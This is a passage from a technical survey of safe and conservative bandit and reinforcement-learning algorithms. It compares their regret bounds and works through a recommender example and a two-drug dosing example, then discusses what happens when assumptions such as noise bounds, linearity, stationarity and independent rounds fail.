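At 10,000 rounds, none of the three floor methods has a guarantee that beats keeping the baseline. The constraint is only part of the reason, because even linear UCB, which has no constraint, has a regret bound of 1,800, more than the 1,400 that the baseline would lose. Among the limit methods, DOSS has a useful guarantee, LC-LUCB's is only slightly better than playing the origin, and Safe-LUCB's is much worse.

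At a million rounds, a constraint on total reward adds almost nothing to regret, and learning accounts for 93% of CLUCB's bound. SCLUCB's safety term is about 83,000, more than three times its learning term. On average, its threshold would force only about 76,000 conservative rounds, which add about 13,000 to the regret. The rest of the safety term allows for unlucky exploration. The safety term is twice the learning term for LC-LUCB and 37 times the learning term for Safe-LUCB, so measuring the constraint's cost helps far more than any refinement of the algorithm.

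The two-phase method has the smallest bound among the floor methods, but it must play all its baseline rounds and know the baseline's gap. Setting an unknown gap to zero raises the number of baseline rounds from 2,300 to about 7,800, and the regret added by the safety constraint from 330 to about 1,100.

### Choosing a method

1. **Decide whether good rounds can make up for bad ones.** If they can, constrain the total. If each round affects a different person or could do lasting damage, constrain every round.
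2. **Name the quantity at risk.** A floor on reward leaves the best action some room. A limit on a separate cost usually puts the best action on the boundary, so SCLUCB's approach of waiting until it can certify that action no longer works.
3. **Measure that quantity if at all possible.** Safe-LUCB is for cases where the cost can only be inferred from the rewards.
4. **Look for a safe action and estimate its slack.** Without one, the choice is between DOSS, R-COLTS and a preliminary search for a safe action, all of which allow some violations.
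5. **Check that the actions the method needs exist.** SEGE, SCLUCB, LC-LUCB and S-COLTS play blends of a safe action and another action. With a list of separate items, the user needs CLUCB, a limit on average cost, or items known to be safe.
6. **Calculate the exploration that the method enforces.** If it takes up most of the run, relax the requirement, find a better safe action or keep the baseline.
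7. **Simulate the methods that remain.** Use plausible parameters and the real horizon, and include the time each round takes to compute.

### A recommender with a revenue floor

An online shop recommends one product, described by 20 features, to each visitor and measures revenue per visit on a scale from 0 to 1. Its current system earns 0.3 on average, and the manager will accept a loss of 5%. Revenue adds up across visitors, so a floor on total revenue is enough. SCLUCB would be unsuitable in any case, because it has to blend the usual recommendation with a random one, and no product is such a blend. GenCB, which protects the revenue actually received, is also unsuitable because it needs a baseline whose revenue stays above zero, and most visits bring in nothing.

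That leaves the two-phase method and CLUCB. With R = 0.5, S = L = λ = 1, δ = 0.01 and an unknown baseline gap, the two-phase method would need about 440 million baseline visits before it tried anything new, while CLUCB could make its first new recommendation after 86. The refined version of CLUCB, which starts from the revenue received, is better for a longer run. After 10,000 exploratory visits, it deducts about 363 from that revenue for noise. If those visits earned only the floor, about 24,000 baseline visits would cover the deduction.

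The choice depends on the assumption that a poor recommendation costs the shop only the revenue from that visit, but the harm can last longer. Moradipari and colleagues describe how one very bad film recommendation can spoil a viewer's opinion of a streaming service. Pacchiano and colleagues give the example of an item that attracts clicks but makes customers less likely to come back.

To test the assumption, the shop can keep a random group of visitors on the old system and compare return rates. With 100,000 visitors in each group and a return rate near 20%, the difference has a standard error of about 0.18 percentage points, so a drop of half a point would probably be detectable. If visitors to the new system return less often, the shop could treat lost customers as a measured cost and limit the average cost of each policy, as OPLB does. OPLB works with a list of products, although its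 search is hard to compute. The group on the old system also shows whether that system still earns 0.3, as CLUCB assumes.

### A drug dose with an unknown toxicity limit

Doctors want to find the best combination of two drugs in a trial with 500 patients. They measure benefit and a toxicity score for each patient, and the expected toxicity score must not exceed 0.3. Each round treats a different patient, so the limit applies to every round. The doctors don't want to rely on Chen and colleagues' argument that small excesses do little harm, so they can't use DOSS. A dose of zero is safe, and smaller doses of any combination are available.

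ROFUL, Hutchinson and colleagues' algorithm, suits this problem because it chooses a promising ratio of the two drugs and then gives the largest dose it can certify as safe at that ratio.

Suppose R = 0.1, S = L = λ = 1 and δ = 0.01, and the best ratio has a toxicity of 0.4 per unit of dose, so the best dose is 0.75. Ignoring noise, if ROFUL chose this ratio from the start, it would give about 35 patients a dose of 0.3 before it could certify a higher one. The dose would reach 0.48 after 250 patients and 0.56 after 500. On average, patients would receive about 61% of the best dose, and changing ratios along the way would lower that average. The doctors can reach higher doses sooner if they have good evidence for a smaller S. For example, if they know that toxicity is at most 0.6 per unit of dose, the first patients can safely receive 0.5.

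The choice here depends on whether toxicity rises in proportion to dose. ROFUL uses results at low doses to certify that higher doses are safe, so its certificates would be wrong for a drug that is harmless up to some threshold and then suddenly toxic.

The doctors can detect this before the average score reaches the limit. Suppose the 35 patients at a dose of 0.3 have an average score of 0.12. If toxicity is proportional to dose, the average at a dose of 0.45 should be 0.18. If 50 patients near that dose averaged 0.27, they would still be under the limit, but the difference of 0.09 would be about three times its standard error. The doctors should then stop raising the dose, return to a dose whose measured scores were clearly acceptable, and fit a model that allows toxicity to rise faster than the dose.

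## When the standard assumptions fail

The safety certificates of the linear methods hold only if the confidence ellipsoid contains the true parameter. The proof that it does assumes a linear model, numerical feedback, a fixed parameter, and known bounds on the noise and the parameter. The methods also assume that an action affects only the current round, and most of them limit only the average outcome. If one of these assumptions is false, an algorithm can keep certifying unsafe actions with no sign of the error in its calculations.

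### Bounds that are too small

The radius β_t has a noise part proportional to R and a part √λ S that covers the bias from regularisation. Setting S too small does the most harm in early rounds. In the running example with a cost limit of 0.5, μ* has length 1. If the user sets S = 0.5, a method that starts with actions of length τ/S treats the whole disc as safe, and its first action can have a cost of twice the limit. Ignoring noise, the ellipsoid contains μ* after a single play of (1, 0). If the learner never explores that direction, μ* stays outside the ellipsoid for about 2,700 rounds.

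An R that is too small can go unnoticed when S is generous. After 1,000 rounds, the radius in the running example is 1.48, of which only 0.48 comes from noise. If the noise is normal with standard deviation 0.3 instead of 0.1, and the learner has explored every direction well, the probability that the ellipsoid excludes the true parameter in that round is about 1 in 200,000. With a standard deviation of 1, the probability is about a third.

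A user can estimate the noise constant R by repeating the safe action. If the noise is normal, a hundred plays are enough to estimate its standard deviation to within about 7%. Dragazis and Pacchiano note that an upper confidence estimate can replace R when it is unknown, and that bounded observations automatically give a bound on it. S has to come from outside knowledge because there are no data to check it against in the first round.

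### Costs that individual people bear

A limit on expected cost protects individual people even less when stronger actions also have more variable effects. In the dosing model of Dragazis and Pacchiano, the realised cost for a patient with features X and dose a is

C = g(a)(⟨X, μ*⟩ + ξ),

where g is a known dose-response curve rising from 0 to 1 and ξ is R-sub-Gaussian noise. The cost stays within τ with probability at least 1 − δ if

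g(a)(⟨X, μ*⟩ + R√(2 log(1/δ))) ≤ τ.

With τ = 0.5, R = 0.1, δ = 0.01 and ⟨X, μ*⟩ = 0.8, g(a) can be at most 0.45. A limit on expected cost would allow up to 0.625. To keep the chance of *any* bad outcome among 10,000 patients below 1%, δ has to be 10^−6, which lowers the maximum g(a) to 0.38.

Their algorithm uses the highest plausible benefit and the highest plausible cost for each patient. If the highest plausible benefit is positive, it gives the largest dose it can certify, and otherwise it gives none. Write c for the patient's true ⟨X, μ*⟩, c′ for its highest plausible value and q for the noise allowance. When both doses are below the maximum, caution lowers g(a) by

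τ/(c + q) − τ/(c′ + q) ≤ (c′ − c)/τ,

because c + q and c′ + q are then both at least τ. The loss is proportional to the remaining uncertainty, so the usual sum over rounds gives regret of order (1 + SL/τ)d√T, up to logarithms.

The model makes learning unusually easy because a tiny dose is as informative as a large one. Dividing C by g(a) gives ⟨X, μ*⟩ plus noise of the same size at every dose. A real toxicity test also has measurement error that doesn't shrink with the dose. If that error has a standard deviation of 0.1, dividing by g(a) = 0.1 raises it to 1. A user would then have to use a larger R or give low-dose results less weight.

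In simulations with 10,000 rounds per setting, the algorithm exceeded the limit in 0.02% of rounds, while a method that limited only expected cost exceeded it in 13% to 24%, depending on the limit. The gap is due more to the methods' different requirements than to their quality. Another test used battery data, with current as the dose and temperature as the cost. Dragazis and Pacchiano fitted a linear model to about half the data and treated it as the true model, so the test doesn't show whether the method would keep real batteries within a temperature limit.

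### Rewards and costs that are not linear

If a drug suddenly becomes toxic above some threshold, the learner can replace the linear model with a richer class of functions, since widening the ellipsoid around the linear model is not a reliable fix. The learner then uses a regression oracle, which is an online prediction method whose total squared error over the run is at most some known E. For a finite class of N functions, E is of order log N.

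Sridharan and Yoo use the oracle to build a substitute for the ellipsoid. They keep every function in the class whose total squared distance from the oracle's past predictions is at most E, and certify an action only if all of these functions put it within the limit. The regret from staying safe is of order

κ√(E D_e T),

where D_e is the eluder dimension, roughly the longest sequence of actions whose outcomes the learner cannot predict from the earlier ones. The factor κ is the loss from moving a promising action into the certified set, per unit of uncertainty. For linear limits, κ is of order 1/τ. If the measured quantity is an S-shaped function of a linear score, κ also grows with the ratio of the curve's steepest slope to its flattest. For the hyperbolic tangent on [−1, 1], their bound on κ is about 5.7 times the linear one.

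As in the linear case, the method needs a safe starting set and full information about the losses. The function class must also contain the true function. If the class is large, checking every plausible function can be impractical.

A floor on total reward requires less. By Cauchy–Schwarz, if an oracle's total squared error is E, its estimate of the total reward of m actions is off by at most √(mE), which is about 447 for m = 10,000 and E = 20. *Conservative Contextual Bandits: Beyond Linear Representations*, by Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2025), uses this approach to extend conservative bandits with an algorithm called C-SquareCB. According to *Conservative Dueling Bandits*, C-SquareCB certifies safety from cumulative predictions, so it needs no confidence ellipsoid.

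For a cost limit with some tolerance, the method in *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh, 2026) uses only the oracle's current predictions. In each round, the learner chooses among K controllers as follows.

1. Give each controller a score equal to its predicted loss plus a weight times its predicted cost.
2. Play each controller other than the one with the lowest score with probability 1/(K + γ × gap), where the gap is its distance from the lowest score and γ controls exploration. The lowest-scoring controller gets the remaining probability.
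3. Use a weight of zero if this keeps the predicted average cost within the budget. Otherwise, use the smallest weight that does, up to a cap of 2/s.

Here s is the slack of some policy. The learner must know s but need not know the policy. Regret is of order √(KTE)/s. The total excess cost is of order √(KTE), and rounds under budget cannot offset rounds over budget. In the basic version, though, a policy may exceed the budget in some conditions if it stays below it in others. A second version applies the budget to every condition and keeps the same regret and excess cost rates, provided that each condition has a policy with slack.

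Pandit and colleagues tested the method on a simulated quadrotor with six controllers and a simulated building with eight thermostat schedules. Its violations were 6 to 9 times lower than those of two methods that adjust the weight according to past violations. On the quadrotor, it also had the lowest final regret, 57 compared with 88 and 94.

The cap on the weight can also be set too low. In the building test, the budget was 10 degree-hours of discomfort a day, and the best allowed policy corresponds to a weight of 0.31. With a cap of 0.1, discomfort stayed near 29 degree-hours a day for the whole run. Energy use was lower than the best allowed policy's, so ordinary regret would have looked excellent despite the excess discomfort. The cap of 2/s is high enough as long as the user overestimates the slack by less than a factor of two.

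### Feedback that only compares two options

When a user says only which of two items is better, the learner observes differences between rewards. If every item has a feature equal to 1, that feature cancels in every comparison, so the learner never finds out its coefficient. CLUCB's test uses the total reward of all past choices, which includes the unknown coefficient once per choice. The uncertainty therefore grows in proportion to the number of exploratory rounds, so the unchanged test can lead to regret proportional to T.

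*Conservative Dueling Bandits* avoids the problem by scoring each item by its probability of beating the best available one. The best item scores 1/2, whatever the unknown coefficient is. If the two displayed items are on average at most c below the best in utility, the better of them scores at least 1/2 − c/4. For instance, a baseline whose utility is 0.4 below the best scores 0.40, and α = 0.1 puts the floor at 0.36. The better item in a pair with c = 0.5 scores at least 0.375, so the learner can show that pair.

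The algorithm for linear utilities, MaxInP-BC, proposes the most uncertain pair among the items that might still be best. If the pair would take the certified total below the floor, it shows the baseline next to the most informative partner instead. By the triangle inequality, that comparison has at least half the uncertainty of the rejected one, so learning continues. With Δ_h as the largest baseline gap in utility and s_b as the lowest baseline score, regret is of order

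d√T/κ + Δ_h d²/(κ²α²s_b²),

up to logarithms, where κ is now the smallest slope of the logistic curve. For utilities that differ by at most 2, κ is about 0.105, so the factor 1/κ² alone is about 91. Because the constraint scores only the better item of each pair, a user may also see one poor item in every round.

In a test with α = 0.05 and results averaged over 50 random problems, the unconstrained version fell to 84% of the baseline's cumulative score and stayed below the required 95% for roughly the first 100 rounds. MaxInP-BC never fell below 99%, but its regret was 1.39 times as high. The result is evidence that the method works in practice, but the proof doesn't cover it because the experiment used a confidence radius only a twentieth of the one in the theorem.

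A second algorithm replaces the linear model with an oracle for logistic regression. It meets the same constraint, and its regret grows more slowly than T whenever the oracle's regret does.

### A parameter that drifts

Least squares gives old and new data equal weight, so a long record delays the learner's response when the parameter changes. Suppose a learner has played one action of length 1 for 10,000 rounds at a cost of 0.40, and the cost then jumps to 0.55, above the limit of 0.5. When the jump happens, the highest plausible cost is about 0.416. With the constants of the running example, and ignoring noise, the learner exceeds the limit for about 15,000 more rounds before the estimate rises enough for the action to fail the safety check.

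Using only the last 1,000 rounds of data would reduce the delay to about 350 rounds. (This differs from a sliding-window constraint, which limits the actions rather than the data.) But the margin would never shrink below about 0.047, because the learner would never have more than 1,000 observations. It could therefore never certify this action if the action's cost were above 0.453.

If the cost can change by at most v per round, the average over the last W rounds lags the current cost by up to about vW/2. The total margin for a repeated action is about 1.48/√W + vW/2, which is smallest at W = (1.48/v)^(2/3). For v = 0.00001, the best window is about 2,800 rounds and the margin is 0.042. Because the margin never shrinks, regret can grow in proportion to T. Each window also needs its own share of the failure probability, so the guarantee no longer automatically covers the whole run.

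### Rewards that an adversary chooses

In the extreme case, past rewards don't reliably predict future ones, so no confidence set can guarantee that the next action is safe. The learner can still compare its total loss with what the baseline would have lost on the same sequence. *Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) shows that the learner can keep its expected loss within 1 of the baseline's while having regret of order √T/p, up to logarithms, against the best fixed action. Here p is the smallest probability the baseline gives to any action, which must be positive.

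Like DUET, their algorithm mixes the baseline with an ordinary learning algorithm. The setting has K separate actions with losses between 0 and 1. Let W = √(2T log K)/p.

1. Start with a weight of 1/W on the learning algorithm and the rest on the baseline.
2. After each round, estimate the losses of all the actions by dividing the observed loss by the probability of the action played and counting zero for the others.
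3. When the baseline's estimated loss since the last restart exceeds that of the best fixed action by more than 2W, double the weight and restart the learning algorithm.

In each phase the learning algorithm loses at most about W to the best fixed action. With a weight of 2^(k−1)/W in phase k, the mixture therefore loses at most 2^(k−1) to the baseline. A phase ends only when the baseline is at least 2W behind, which puts the learning algorithm at least W ahead of the baseline and the mixture at least 2^(k−1) ahead. If phase k is the last, the total loss is at most

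2^(k−1) − (1 + 2 + … + 2^(k−2)) = 1.

Unlike a floor set at a fraction of the baseline's reward, this protection doesn't depend on where zero lies on the reward scale. The learner also doesn't need to know what the baseline earns. But, as with DUET, the guarantee covers only the expected loss. A learner could lose 10,000 in one run out of a hundred and gain 100 in each of the others, and its average loss would still be 1.

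The algorithm is also very slow to leave a mediocre baseline. With ten actions, p = 0.05 and a million rounds, W is about 43,000. If the baseline loses 0.1 more per round than the best action, the first doubling comes after about 860,000 rounds, ignoring noise in the estimates.

Müller and colleagues prove that keeping the loss relative to the baseline constant forces worst-case regret of order at least √(T/p). *Prudent-Banker* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) matches this rate up to logarithmic factors. For a uniform baseline, p is 1/K and the rate is the usual √(KT), so the safety requirement doesn't worsen it. The improvement over √T/p doesn't help in the example, because the threshold in the printed algorithm has a larger constant and is lower than the earlier threshold only when p is below about 0.02.

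Prudent-Banker also handles late feedback, such as patient outcomes that arrive weeks after treatment. Missing results can make the baseline look worse than it is, so the algorithm raises its threshold to allow for them. If the delays total D rounds, the regret bound grows by a term of order √(D/p). The theorem limits the expected loss relative to the baseline to order log D, although the abstract describes this loss as constant.

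### Actions that change what happens next

In a bandit, playing the baseline always adds to the reward budget. In reinforcement learning, an action also changes the learner's next state, so playing the baseline may not rebuild the budget for some time. For example, a shop that has run out of stock cannot restore the old policy's revenue simply by returning to that policy.

*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) considers several ways to state the constraint. A floor on realised rewards is impossible to guarantee, since even the best policy can be unlucky. A floor on each policy's long-run average ignores the rewards collected before the policy reaches its long-run behaviour. The paper instead requires the expected total reward of the sequence of policies played so far to be at least (1 − α) times what the baseline would have earned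 if played from the start.

CUCRL2 applies CLUCB's test to whole policies, with an extra allowance, each time the policy changes, for starting in an unfavourable state. Its regret is still of order √T, but the bound on the number of steps that use the baseline grows like √T instead of staying constant.

That bound also depends on the longest average time any policy could take to get from one state to another, which the proof requires to be finite. In an inventory problem with seven stock levels, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the bound exceeds four million steps for a run of 70,000. In simulations of this problem, CUCRL2 met the constraint at every level of α tested, while the unconstrained algorithm often broke it early on. The simulated version also re-evaluated old policies with new data, which the regret proof doesn't allow.

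The bandit argument carries over much better when the learner works in episodes of fixed length that all start from the same state. A whole episode then counts as one action, and every baseline episode adds to the budget. The number of baseline episodes grows only as log T, with the same dependence on α and the baseline gap as in CLUCB.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, an algorithm for problems with a limit on cost. SOOPER starts with a cautious policy that is safe under every model of the environment considered plausible at the outset. Before each action, it adds the cost so far in the episode to the highest plausible cost of taking the action and then following the cautious policy. It takes the action if the sum is below the budget and otherwise switches to the cautious policy. For example, suppose the budget is 10, the cost so far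 is 6, and the predicted future cost is 3. SOOPER takes the action if the allowance for uncertainty is 0.5, which brings the sum to 9.5, but not if the allowance is 1.5, which brings it to 10.5.

With high probability, this keeps the expected cost of every episode within the budget, although the actual cost of an episode can still exceed it. The proof requires known bounds on how sharply the environment responds to actions and on the complexity of its dynamics. As with S in a linear bandit, setting these bounds too low can make the uncertainty allowance too small. Wendl and colleagues use neural networks in their experiments, so the size of the allowance depends on how well the networks estimate their own errors.
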